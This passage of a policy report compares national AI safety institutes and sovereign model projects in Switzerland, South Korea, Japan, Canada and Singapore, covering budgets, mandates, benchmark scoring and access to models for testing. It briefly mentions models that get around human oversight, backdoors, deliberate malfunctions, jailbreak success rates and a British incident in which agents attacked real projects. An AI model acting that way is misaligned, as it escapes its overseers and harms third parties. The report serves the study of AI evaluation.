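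Three months later, the government had not settled the institute's mandate. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty, and to have no role in regulation. Researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, want it to also cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, health care and policing.

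Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were competing to host it. Neither a winner nor a budget appears to have been announced by early December.

The narrow mandate looks better for a new institute because Germany already has regulators for privacy and product safety, and Europe's worst shortage is of people who can test frontier models. But Bitkom has its own interest in a narrow mandate, since its members would rather not face another regulator.

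Wählisch warns that an institute can find a serious danger and have no way to make anyone act on it. Germany could solve part of this problem through EU law. DE-AISI could pass its findings to the AI Office, which can order a developer to fix a model. The Commission could perhaps also appoint German or French testers as independent experts, which would give them access that doesn't depend on a company's consent. The action plan says the EU's evaluation capacity should build on expertise in the member states, but doesn't say how.

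If this worked, Europe would have both the power to demand access and people who could use it. For now, Germany can supply few of those people, and France's best are already occupied with other work.

### Apertus and Mistral

Switzerland, which is outside the EU and the international network, has focused on building a model. The federal technology institutes in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions. They trained both from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, and around 40 percent of the text was not in English.

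By the usual rule of thumb, training the larger version took about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is just under two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so Article 55 would not normally apply.

The team began its safety work with the training text, filtering out toxic material and personal data and removing pages from websites that had since opted out of AI crawling. It also left some tokens out of the training objective, which makes the model less likely to repeat its sources word for word.

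After pre-training, the developers taught the model to follow instructions and then rewarded it for better answers. For controversial subjects, they wrote a charter based on Swiss values such as neutrality and consensus and used an automated judge to score answers against it. This is alignment work in a fairly full sense because the team chose the principles, ran the training and published the method.

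The team's technical report gives results on public benchmarks for social bias, toxic language and harmful requests, including tests in several languages. These tests can catch common failures, but they can't replace a skilled red team that keeps changing its attacks.

Outsiders can do that work themselves, because the Swiss team released the parameters, the training code, the scripts that rebuild the training data, and versions of the model saved at different points in training. Researchers can use these to trace when a behaviour appeared and which text may have caused it, which they cannot do with an ordinary open-weight model.

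No safety institute appears to have published an evaluation of Apertus. This is understandable, since institutes with few staff prioritize more dangerous models, but people who use Apertus in Romansh or Swiss German have to rely mostly on its developers' own tests.

Mistral discloses much less. It releases the parameters of many of its models but not their training data or saved versions from training. Its first model, in 2023, came with a notice that it had no moderation mechanisms. Two of its 2024 models did badly in Chae and colleagues' safety test, in which more than half of the attacks succeeded.

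EU law may matter more for Mistral than for Apertus. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, twice the EU's threshold. As a signatory of the code of practice, Mistral has to report to the AI Office on the risks of any model above that threshold. The office may therefore know much about Mistral's safety work that isn't public.

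INESIA could test Mistral's open-weight models without asking anyone outside France. But the French government promotes Mistral as a national champion, so a poor result would be awkward for the ministers INESIA answers to. Publishing results from the same tests on Mistral's models, Apertus and a few other foreign models would be an easy way for INESIA to show its independence.

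## South Korea

South Korea is the most direct test of whether companies gain safety expertise by building models. Its government has supported several companies in training large models from scratch, and the country has a safety institute that can test them. The companies have become good at training and measuring models. There is much less evidence that they have learned as much about safety, and the government's contest gave them hardly any points for safety work.

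### The national model project

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched its "independent AI foundation model" project in June 2025. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ministry wanted a Korean model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. The project began with five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The ministry gives the teams processors and data, and eliminates some teams at each stage.

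To count as independent, a team had to do everything from designing the model to pre-training it. DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, reports that teams could use open-source designs but had to discard any trained parameter values and train from scratch. Teams also had to disclose what they had borrowed and ensure that no licence or foreign supplier could restrict the model's future development.

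Naver Cloud failed this test. It scored well enough to advance at the first evaluation, in January 2026, but the ministry eliminated it. According to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the stated reason was the parameters of an encoder, a component that turns images or sound into signals a language model can process. The ministry also eliminated NC AI for a low score, although it had planned to drop only one team. The ministry then reopened the contest to fill a place, and critics accused it of changing the rules.

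The ministry wrote the independence rule to keep control of the technology, but the rule also has a safety benefit. A model trained from scratch can't inherit a backdoor or a political bias from another developer's parameters. It can still pick up either from its training data, and its own safety training may be poor.

The newcomer was Motif Technologies, a start-up with about 30 people. It reached the level of the leading Chinese open-weight models in about five months using about 700 processors, according to *독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나* (안, 2026), a column by a Sejong University lecturer who read all four teams' technical reports.

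In August the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. Each of the three will get to use processors worth about 40 billion won ($30 million) for six months, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026), a record of the ministry's briefing.

### How the ministry scored the models

The second evaluation was scored out of 100 points. The ministry at first refused to name the best team in each category, but did so two days later after complaints, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). The ministry did not release any team's total score.

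| Part of the evaluation | Points | What it covered | Best score | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 25 | Agents, coding, general performance, scientific reasoning | Motif, 11.9 | 9.48 |
| Test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA) | 15 | Mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean, following instructions | SK Telecom, 13.4 | 13.05 |
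| Ten outside experts | 35 | Strategy, technology, future plans, effects on the AI industry | LG, 29.5 | 28.8 |
| 49 professional users | 15 | Usefulness in practice | SK Telecom, 11.6 | 17.6 for both user groups |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | Usefulness in practice | LG, 7.6 | 17.6 for both user groups |

Motif finished last overall, despite having the highest raw score on the international index. It scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*.

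Motif objected that the scoring formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG to about four points. That reduction was simple arithmetic, because an index with a maximum of 100 counted for 25 points. Motif's main problem was that the other 75 points depended on other criteria.

The vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, said Motif had done less well on usability and applicability. By contrast, he said, SK Telecom had deployed its model commercially on a large scale, and Upstage had connected its model to the web portal Daum and worked with a Korean chip company (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The contest therefore favoured companies that could get a model into use, which is a reasonable aim for industrial policy. The ministry says it agreed the criteria with the teams beforehand.

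The original performance target, 95 percent of the frontier, had much less influence. Meeting it would have required an index score above 57, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). No team came close, and LG advanced with a score about half that of the leading Claude model.

### How much safety counted

Safety was one of the seven areas in the NIA test. If the seven areas had equal weight, safety was worth about 2 of the 100 points and reliability about 2 more.

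The teams' NIA scores were also close. The best was 13.4 and the average was 13.05, so no team can have scored below 12, and the gap between first and last was at most 1.4 points. The gap in the user evaluation was 5 points, so a team with a spare month would have been wiser to spend it on usability than on safety training.

The larger benchmark component almost entirely omitted safety. The nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index include office work, banking tasks, coding and physics (서, 2026, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*). One measures how often a model makes up facts, which concerns reliability, but none measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests or resists attacks.

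The experts may have given some credit for safety. The ministry praised LG for reliability and risk management, and LG had the highest expert score. But that score was only 0.7 points above the average, and the published criteria for the experts do not mention safety.

According to DigitalToday, the Korean AI Safety Institute helped assess the safety and reliability of the models entered in the project's first stage, as part of the NIA test, which was then worth only 10 points. In a November interview, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, listed safety evaluations for the project among its achievements (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). It is unclear from the interview what role the institute played in the second stage.

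Neither the ministry nor the institute appears to have published safety results for individual entries, so the public cannot tell how safe Motif's model was compared with the other three.

The institute's position also made independence difficult. It belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body under the ministry that runs the contest. ETRI competed in the first stage as a member of NC AI's team, according to its magazine, the ETRI Webzine. There is no sign that this affected the scores, and NC AI was eliminated, but a tester would normally avoid marking its parent organisation's work.

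### What the companies have learned

Training a model from scratch seems to teach a team how to evaluate one. 안 compared the benchmark results in the Korean companies' technical reports and found several cases in which two companies had tested the same foreign model without seeing each other's results. SK Telecom and Upstage both ran DeepSeek's V4 Flash on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and got 32.1 and 32.3. Where two companies had both run other tests, their results were also within about one point.

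The developers' own figures were less dependable. LG's report quoted the official score of 31 for the Chinese model GLM-5.1 on the same exam, but SK Telecom measured 28. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests caution about any score a company reports for its own model.

The same caution applies to the Korean companies' safety claims. The strengths they advertised included safety tests they had written themselves, according to 안. A developer that writes, runs and reports on its own tests can easily miss failures it didn't think of. Safety tests are also harder to score than exams, because someone has to judge whether an answer would really help an attacker.

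In the safety test by Chae and colleagues, more than a third of attacks succeeded against a small LG model from 2024. That gives some reason for concern, but it is weak evidence about LG's current model, K-EXAONE 2.0, which is much newer.

Outsiders could easily find out whether LG has improved. LG and SK Telecom have released their latest models under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. A university group could repeat the 750 attacks on them in Korean and English, and could also compare them with Motif 3, which is available for research.

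Organisations other than LG, SK Telecom and Upstage have done some of the most visible safety work in the country:

- KT, a telecoms company, released XL-SafetyBench in June 2026. It has 5,500 items that reflect the languages and cultures of ten countries, including South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Seventeen experts from companies, government and universities took part, according to 서 (2026), in *KT, AI 안전성·문화적 민감성 평가 벤치마크 'XL-SafetyBench' 공개*.
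- Researchers at ETRI built Safe LLaVA, a group of six models that read images and text and have safety features in their structure. They also released a test called HoliSafe. ETRI says the models are ten times safer than "global standards", which is hard to interpret without knowing the comparison. The name suggests that they started from LLaVA, an open American model.
- Selectstar, a private company, tests and red-teams AI services that businesses already use, according to 정 (2026), in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*.

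These examples weaken the case that a country has to train large models in order to do useful safety research. KT's test needed people who knew ten cultures, and ETRI seems to have adapted an existing model. The Korean companies have the training data and saved versions of their models that alignment researchers want, but the contest gave them little reason to use these for safety research.

### The safety institute

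The institute opened on 27 November 2024. It assesses dangers such as models that help with chemical and biological weapons or get around human oversight, according to Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment*. It also tests hacking ability and the behaviour of autonomous agents. Kim's anniversary interview gives no figures for staff or budget, which makes it hard to compare the institute with Britain's.

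South Korea's AI Safety Institute has tested many models but published little about them. In May 2026 it released a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had evaluated over 16 months. The list gave the models' names and the types of tests but no results, according to 이 (2026), *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*.

The main exception was Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the internet company Kakao. The ministry published the model's safety evaluation in December 2025 and said the model had done better than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both of the older models date from 2024, so this was an easy comparison. In June 2026 the institute published its first report with detailed figures, on a joint test with Singapore, but withheld the models' names.

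People in the industry told 이 that the institute may have held back results because they would expose the gap between Korean models and foreign ones. This is speculation, but the institute does have an incentive to do so, because it answers through ETRI to a ministry that wants its national models to look good.

The ministry defended the institute in August by saying that hardly any government publishes evaluations of commercial models. It told Money Today (*Can't verify safety before launch?*, 2026) that Britain had done so only twice, in joint projects with the United States. That count is too low, because Britain's AISI had already published results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

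Kim has promised to publish as much as possible in future, unless the company concerned refuses. This would be a big improvement, but the institute doesn't need a company's permission to publish results on the national models. It can download the open-weight versions, test them and publish what it finds, provided the ministry lets it.

Closed models are harder to test. None of the 42 evaluations took place before a model's release, and Money Today found that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for early testing. The institute has since taken part in assessments before Kakao and the National Assembly put AI into use, but these were checks of services before launch, not of new models before release.

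Agreements with foreign companies haven't yet solved the problem of access to models. The ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and one with Anthropic in June, and the institute signed its own with OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to share evaluation methods and to run joint tests with the institute's Korean data. Anthropic's agreement includes red-teaming of agents and tests of misuse in Korean. Five months later, Kim still described access to models as a future task. He said companies don't give the institute access just because it wants to test something, so Korea would have to secure access through diplomacy and law.

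Korean-language tests are the institute's best argument for access. Kim notes that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and English, which fits what Hawkins and colleagues found in other languages. A company in California may know that its model refuses to help with fraud in English but have little idea how it responds when asked in Korean to help scam pensioners.

Kim also wants better facilities, and the institute has asked the government for a test site cut off from outside networks, with processors and tools that Korean companies could share. Britain's July incident, in which agents used open internet access to attack real projects, shows why such a site would be worth the money. Kim expects agent tests to need more computing power because the tasks are longer and testers must repeat them. He wants specialist private companies to do some of the work, since people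 who can judge advice on chemical weapons are unlikely to be experts on teenage addiction.

Eighty volunteers began reporting AI errors and dangers in November, and the institute checks their reports and shares them with the companies. It plans to open a website in early 2027 where the rest of the public can submit complaints. These reports could reveal local problems that no benchmark covers, although volunteers are unlikely to notice a hidden backdoor.

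Much less of the institute's alignment research is visible. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Research* lists fundamental safety technology and future risks among its subjects, but this is weak evidence of what the institute's researchers can do.

### What the Framework Act requires

South Korea's Framework Act on AI took effect in January 2026. Schwab and colleagues found that Korea was the only country in their sample to have written its own binding risk-assessment duties for developers. The other such duties come from the EU. The Korean law refers to broader concerns such as public health, critical infrastructure and financial stability, but doesn't name weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

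Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the Act also requires developers to evaluate their models. In their section on evaluation, they count Article 30 as a binding duty on the company that built the model. But in their abstract, they say no such duty exists outside the EU, and when they group countries, they name only the EU as having binding duties on developers.

The wording of Article 30 fits the abstract better. The article is mainly about government support for testing and certification. Under it, companies that develop or provide "high-impact" AI must try to have it certified in advance, which is much weaker than a requirement to test it. The article is binding law in form, which may explain why Schwab and colleagues counted it.

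Article 32 is stricter, requiring developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling accidents, and report the results to the ministry. But it covers only models above a computing threshold, which the government's decree sets at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. By the estimates Schwab and colleagues used, no Korean company had trained a model that large by July 2026. The country's main safety duty therefore doesn't seem to apply to any of its national models yet.

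The institute has no power to fill this gap. Kim says that it provides evidence, while companies and the government decide whether to release or restrict a model.

### The frontier project planned for 2027

The government now thinks its national models are too far behind. In October it announced a separate project to build a frontier model, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment. The project is due to start in March 2027, a month after the existing contest is supposed to choose its two finalists, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

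South Korea is building its own AI models partly because it fears losing access to foreign technology. After the American government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced plans for a Korean cybersecurity model by the end of 2026. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that developers would build it by training the existing national models on security data. Bae later also cited cyber threats as a reason for the frontier project. Ryu said in August that leading countries were increasingly treating AI models as national security assets.

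A model that is better at finding security flaws is usually also better at exploiting them, so the cybersecurity model would be a good candidate for Korea's first pre-release evaluation. Because the government is sponsoring the model, evaluators would not need a foreign company's permission to access it.

Some experts doubt that Korea needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the national models with few users. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, because the most advanced models will have improved by next year.

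The announced budget has no money for safety. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion won for training data. These two amounts make up the whole budget. Participating companies have to match the investment and could spend some of their own money on safety, and the government may pay for testing from another budget, but nobody appears to have announced either.

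This omission matters more than it did in the first contest. Ten thousand such processors could probably perform 10^26 operations within a few months, so the new model may be the first Korean one to which Article 32 applies. Its developers would then have to assess risks that no Korean team has encountered in its own models. One percent of the public investment would be 47 billion won ($35 million), about as much as Britain's Alignment Project had for its 60 grants.

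The government also plans to take shares in the venture, so that the public benefits if it makes money. A bad safety result could then cost the state money as well as embarrass it, which is another reason to let the institute publish without the ministry's approval. But as a shareholder, the government could also require the venture, without waiting for a new law, to give the institute early access to every model, with the filters off and enough time to test it.

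## Japan and Canada

Japan and Canada both set up safety institutes in 2024, and neither country legally requires developers to test their models. Japan's institute has mostly written guides for companies, while Canada's has relied heavily on grants to academic researchers. Both governments now want their institutes to test frontier models themselves, but as of early December 2026, neither institute appears to have published such a test.

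### Japan's institute and its guides

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024. Like France's INESIA, it is a partnership of existing bodies. According to its overview (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026), twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five technical organisations such as RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics (NII). A small secretariat inside the government's IT agency, IPA, runs the work. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

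The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) described the drawbacks of this structure in its annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The partners handle information under different rules, and several layers of oversight make it hard to act quickly. The differing rules could make it harder to get access to unreleased models, because developers want to know exactly who will see them. Limits on civil-service pay also make it hard to recruit AI specialists.

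In April 2026 the institute had 31 staff, some on loan from IPA or RIKEN. Its supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 was ¥380 million (about $2.5 million).

Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府), in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), concluded that J-AISI could neither build evaluation tools nor evaluate models by itself. It was not checking models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's opinions. It had ended up only producing guides for companies because it lacked staff and money. The economy ministry (経済産業省) had reached a similar conclusion in January in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026).

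Two of those guides are about testing. One explains what a company should look for when it evaluates an AI system, and the other explains how to red-team one. The latest version of the red-teaming guide includes detailed procedures and a report from a trial on a prototype system, so a company can follow the method step by step.

In September 2025 J-AISI also released free software that turns the guides into tests, along with the source code and test questions. J-AISI describes the tool as its own work, but according to the Cabinet Office, contractors such as NEC apparently built it. About ten companies have since joined a task force to suggest improvements.

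The guides and the tool should help a Japanese bank check its new chatbot. They are much less useful to a government that wants to know whether next month's frontier model can attack the electricity grid, because finding out requires someone to design hard tests and run them on the model.

J-AISI has some testing experience, mainly from the international network's joint tests. In October 2026 it held its first technical workshop with South Korea's institute, where the Korean side presented its work on red-teaming models that handle more than text. Thirty people attended over two days, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*.

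### Japan's plan to test models itself

Japan's government gave J-AISI ¥8.8 billion (about $59 million) in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, 23 times as much as the year before. That is about two-thirds of what Britain's AISI spends in a year. But some of the money will pay for robot safety research, and supplementary budgets are not regular funding. A committee of the governing party has asked for a stable annual grant.

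In December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for a staff of 200, on a par with Britain's, but the Cabinet Office's roadmap aims for 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

Some of the new staff will come from other ministries for only a year or two. In April the Cabinet Office was seeking 13 such officials, of whom five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification, and three on AI security and national defence. The institute is hiring researchers separately and will depend on them for technical work, because an official on loan may leave just after learning to run a good evaluation.

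The plan is to build a test environment and use it to examine whether people could misuse frontier models, for example to make chemical or biological weapons. J-AISI would later test agents and robots as well.

Access to the models is a harder problem. J-AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, but the published terms don't mention testing models before release. They cover sharing information, developing tools and exchanging views. The governing party's committee wants foreign developers to commission pre-release tests from J-AISI. As in South Korea, the best reason the institute can give them to do so is probably that it can test for misuse in the local language.

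Japan has had some success in getting model access for its banks. According to *Against Comparative Advantage*, by featuresandtargets, the US treasury secretary reportedly told the Japanese government that selected Japanese banks would get Claude Mythos. That would help the banks find flaws in their own systems, but it would not let Japanese testers study the model's dangers or publish their findings.

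In June 2026, Japan's government released a draft revision of its national AI plan calling for more cooperation with foreign agencies and developers on AI misuse, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

### Safety work in Japan's public laboratories

Japan has more expertise than J-AISI's small staff suggests. The Cabinet Office found that national research institutes knew a good deal about AI safety, but that J-AISI only used their finished work and did not direct it. For instance, NII created data for making Japanese models' answers safer, and J-AISI then offered that data to other countries under its own name.

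The best-known dataset of this kind is AnswerCarefully, a collection of 1,800 sensitive questions with reference answers. The questions were written by hand to reflect life in Japan rather than simply translated from an English test. Training a Japanese model on the data made its answers safer without making its ordinary answers less useful. This is alignment research on a modest scale, and a small team could do it without a frontier model. Satoshi Sekine, who helped create the dataset, is now a deputy director of J-AISI.

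A fixed set of test questions becomes less informative once developers have trained on it. NICT, Japan's national communications research institute, is developing a system that automatically and continually tests models with borderline questions. In October 2026 it announced plans to put the system into practice with two companies, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet. They hope to have it running in the next fiscal year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026).

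J-AISI is also leading a project to build shared safety and security benchmarks for Japanese generative AI, which its director described in *JAI-Trust* (村上, 2026). The Cabinet Office wants this to become Japan's distinctive approach, in which companies and researchers build the benchmarks together and the government can run them. This could produce better tests than J-AISI could write alone. However, J-AISI would need to keep some questions secret and write some without the companies' help, or developers would be helping to write the tests for their own models.

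### Japan's national models

Japanese developers have trained some models from scratch and adapted others from existing ones. NII's LLM-jp project, Preferred Networks (PLaMo) and the telecoms company NTT (tsuzumi 2) trained theirs from scratch. The Swallow models, from the Institute of Science Tokyo and the national research institute AIST, include several adaptations of Llama. The online retailer Rakuten built its 2024 model, Rakuten AI 7B, on a Mistral model.

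LLM-jp is the most useful of these for safety research because the project has released training data as well as parameters. Researchers can search that data for text that may have caused a model's bad behavior, as they can with Switzerland's Apertus.

Japan's government now wants a much larger domestic effort. In December 2025, Takaichi told ministers to develop a general-purpose base model for robots and other machines. SoftBank, Sony and Honda support the National Foundation Model Initiative, according to featuresandtargets.

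Many of the organisations that could test these models also build them. NII and AIST are partners in J-AISI, and Preferred Networks is helping to deploy NICT's testing system. South Korea's institute has a similar conflict of interest through ETRI. J-AISI could reduce its conflict by having its own staff run the tests on open-weight Japanese models.

### Testing through government purchases

Japan's AI law, fully in force since September 2025, mainly promotes research and adoption and does not require developers to evaluate their models. The government has more influence over companies that want to sell to it.

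Its 2026 guideline on procuring generative AI comes with check sheets that require testing before a system's release and again after major updates. The second test matters because even a seemingly harmless update can weaken a model's safeguards.

The guideline could influence a large market. The government planned to offer its own AI platform, Gennai, to more than 100,000 officials from about May 2026. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* predicts that the government's use of AI will set informal standards for suppliers' security and record-keeping.

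Procurement tests have a narrower purpose than a safety institute's tests. A ministry needs to know whether a system will leak data or give officials bad answers, and has little reason to test whether the underlying model can design a weapon. If suppliers run the tests themselves, the state learns only what they report. J-AISI could make the procurement rules more useful by repeating a few of the tests each year and publishing any large differences from the suppliers' results.

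### Canada's institute and its money

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024. *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024) presented it as part of a package with a voluntary code for developers and a proposed AI law. The bill died in Parliament two months later, so the institute has no legal power behind it.

Unlike its British and American counterparts, Canada's institute has kept the word "safety" in its name, at least in government statements up to October 2026. It now shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

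Canada's institute started with C$50 million over five years. In June 2026 the government promised another C$50 million in its "AI for All" strategy (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). This money is for tracking new risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". It is about 2 percent of the strategy's total spending, which *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) puts at C$2.3 billion. Britain's AISI spends more than twice the new C$50 million in a single year.

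The strategy also includes a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products and more money for technical standards. The government wants to work with frontier companies to protect Canada from cyberattacks, but the safety measures do not require those companies to let the institute test their models.

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute divides its research into two parts, according to its website. Academics propose some of the projects and receive grants through CIFAR, a research charity. The government chooses the others, which include joint tests with foreign institutes, and draws on the National Research Council, the federal research agency.

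### Grants through CIFAR

*Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) reports that CIFAR announced its safety research program on the same day the institute was announced. The program's early grants included at least two alignment projects. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is studying how to extract explanations from language models to make their reasoning safer and easier to interpret. Gillian Hadfield is studying whether debate and shared reasoning about norms can help align AI systems. Canada also helps fund Britain's Alignment Project.

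Grants suit Canada because it has some of the world's most respected AI researchers, many of whom would never take a government job. Academics who choose their own questions may also pursue ideas that a ministry would consider too speculative.

But a grant program can't respond quickly to a new model. If a company releases one with alarming hacking capabilities, the government needs people who can drop other work and test it that week. A professor with two doctoral students and a three-year research plan can't easily do that. The new strategy's 70 or so additional CIFAR research chairs won't solve this problem, because they are for AI research in general.

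### The National Research Council's new laboratory

The National Research Council Canada (NRC) is using the institute's money to set up an AI Safety Lab for this kind of work. In *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)*, it advertised for a mid-career researcher to "establish and lead" the lab. In *AI Evaluation Specialist (CS-2)*, it advertised for someone to build the testing infrastructure and run large-scale evaluations of agents based on frontier models.

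These are the right skills, but the lab is starting late. National Research Council Canada's *Jobs available now* listed the lab lead position with a date of 11 November 2026, almost exactly two years after the institute launched. The NRC may have had staff working on evaluations before then, but it was apparently still looking for someone to run the lab.

The institute has also published little guidance for evaluators. The first article on its blog, posted in July 2026, covers what information evaluators should share about their tests. This is a sensible subject, since a score means little unless readers know which version of a model the testers used and how they prompted it. The advice will be more convincing when the institute can apply it to its own results.

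For now, Canada looks to Britain for testing expertise. The two countries renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, the day after Britain's AI minister confirmed that AISI had regained access to American models. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) describes the partnership as combining Canadian research with British testing. The countries agreed to share information regularly on frontier models and evaluation methods, including through intelligence channels, but they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

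Canada has been more active in diplomacy. The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a new international safety organisation with his foreign counterparts in September. Nichols (2026) reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the government joined the declaration in November, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Such agreements may eventually improve access, but Canada will still need people who can use it.

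### Cohere

Cohere is Canada's leading developer of language models and sells them mostly to businesses and governments. In 2026 it bought Aleph Alpha, a German developer. The Canadian government describes Canada as "home to one of only a handful of frontier model companies", presumably meaning Cohere. However, Schwab and colleagues place Cohere below the frontier based on estimated computing power.

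Cohere published a safety framework in 2025 that concentrates on the harms business customers are likely to face, such as discriminatory decisions and insecure code. This focus suits Cohere's market, but it gives outsiders less evidence about rarer and more serious dangers, such as help with weapons.

The NRC's new lab could supply some of that evidence, because Cohere has released the parameters of several of its models. Testing those models first would give the lab practice and be useful to the Canadian agencies that buy from Cohere.

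### Whether specialisation is enough

There is a good case for letting Japan and Canada specialise. Skilled testers are scarce, and it would be wasteful for ten countries to each spend five months building their own version of AISI's Zero Energy range. Japan can write tests of Japanese-language misuse that no British team could, and Canadian academics can work on alignment problems that government testers don't have time for. Fewer organisations would also hold unfiltered models, which would reduce the risk of a leak or of another incident like AISI's in July.

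This arrangement works only if the testing countries keep their access and share what they find. When AISI lost its early access in September, any country that relied on British tests lost its advance warning. Canada could only lobby in response. A partner's agreement with the developer may also prevent it from sharing the details of a dangerous flaw.

A country that can't test models will find it hard to judge other people's tests. If OpenAI and AISI disagreed about a model's hacking ability, the Canadian government would need someone who could read the logs and decide whether the agent had really failed or the test setup was faulty. People mostly learn to do this by running tests themselves.

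featuresandtargets makes a related argument about building models. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against making steel because it had no natural advantage in it, but by 1981 the bank considered a Korean company the world's most efficient steel producer. On this view, countries can create new strengths by investing in them. One success is weak evidence, because many governments have subsidised industries that never became competitive. But the argument is more convincing for testing than for building frontier models, since a competent evaluation team costs millions of dollars a year and a frontier model costs billions.

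Full specialisation therefore looks like a mistake for countries this rich. Neither needs to match Britain, but each could afford 20 or 30 permanent technical staff who can test any public model within days of its release. They could start by repeating one of AISI's published evaluations with Inspect on a model that anyone can buy. If their results differed from Britain's, both countries would learn something, and if the results matched, each would have a team that could take over part of the work the next time AISI lost its access.

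## Singapore and the international joint testing exercises

Singapore has done more hands-on testing than Japan or Canada, although it is much smaller and builds its national model on imported ones. Its safety institute has helped lead all three joint tests that the international network has published. Some other members designed tests and ran models in these exercises, while others mostly translated prompts and marked answers.

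### SEA-LION

AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, developed SEA-LION, a family of open large language models (LLMs) for Southeast Asia that covers 13 regional languages. According to Fulcrum, the government launched it in December 2023, citing a "strategic need to develop sovereign capabilities in LLMs".

The team has adapted models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* lists a 2024 version based on Google's Gemma 2. Because the team can easily change its base model, it would be hard for any one supplier to stop its work. But each new base has its own safeguards and biases, so the team has to repeat its safety tests after each switch.

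Other countries build on SEA-LION. Fulcrum reports that Indonesia's Sahabat-AI used it as a base, while Chavez lists Sahabat-AI among the models built on Llama. Both can be true because some versions of SEA-LION are adapted from Llama. If Sahabat-AI used one of those versions, teams in Singapore and Indonesia have each retrained Llama since Meta tested it.

### The institute and its tools

Two organisations share the work of Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University leads the research. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, sets policy, deals with foreign institutes and helps with the technical work. IMDA also promotes Singapore's digital industry, which could make it reluctant to publish bad news about local products.

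The centre has a S$50 million grant that started in October 2022, according to Singapore AISI's *About Us*. The grant is older than the institute and also pays for other work, such as helping businesses share data safely, so it is not a good measure of what Singapore spends on testing AI. The joint reports give a rough idea of how many people are involved. Adan and colleagues estimate that each of the last two reports had 12 authors from Singapore.

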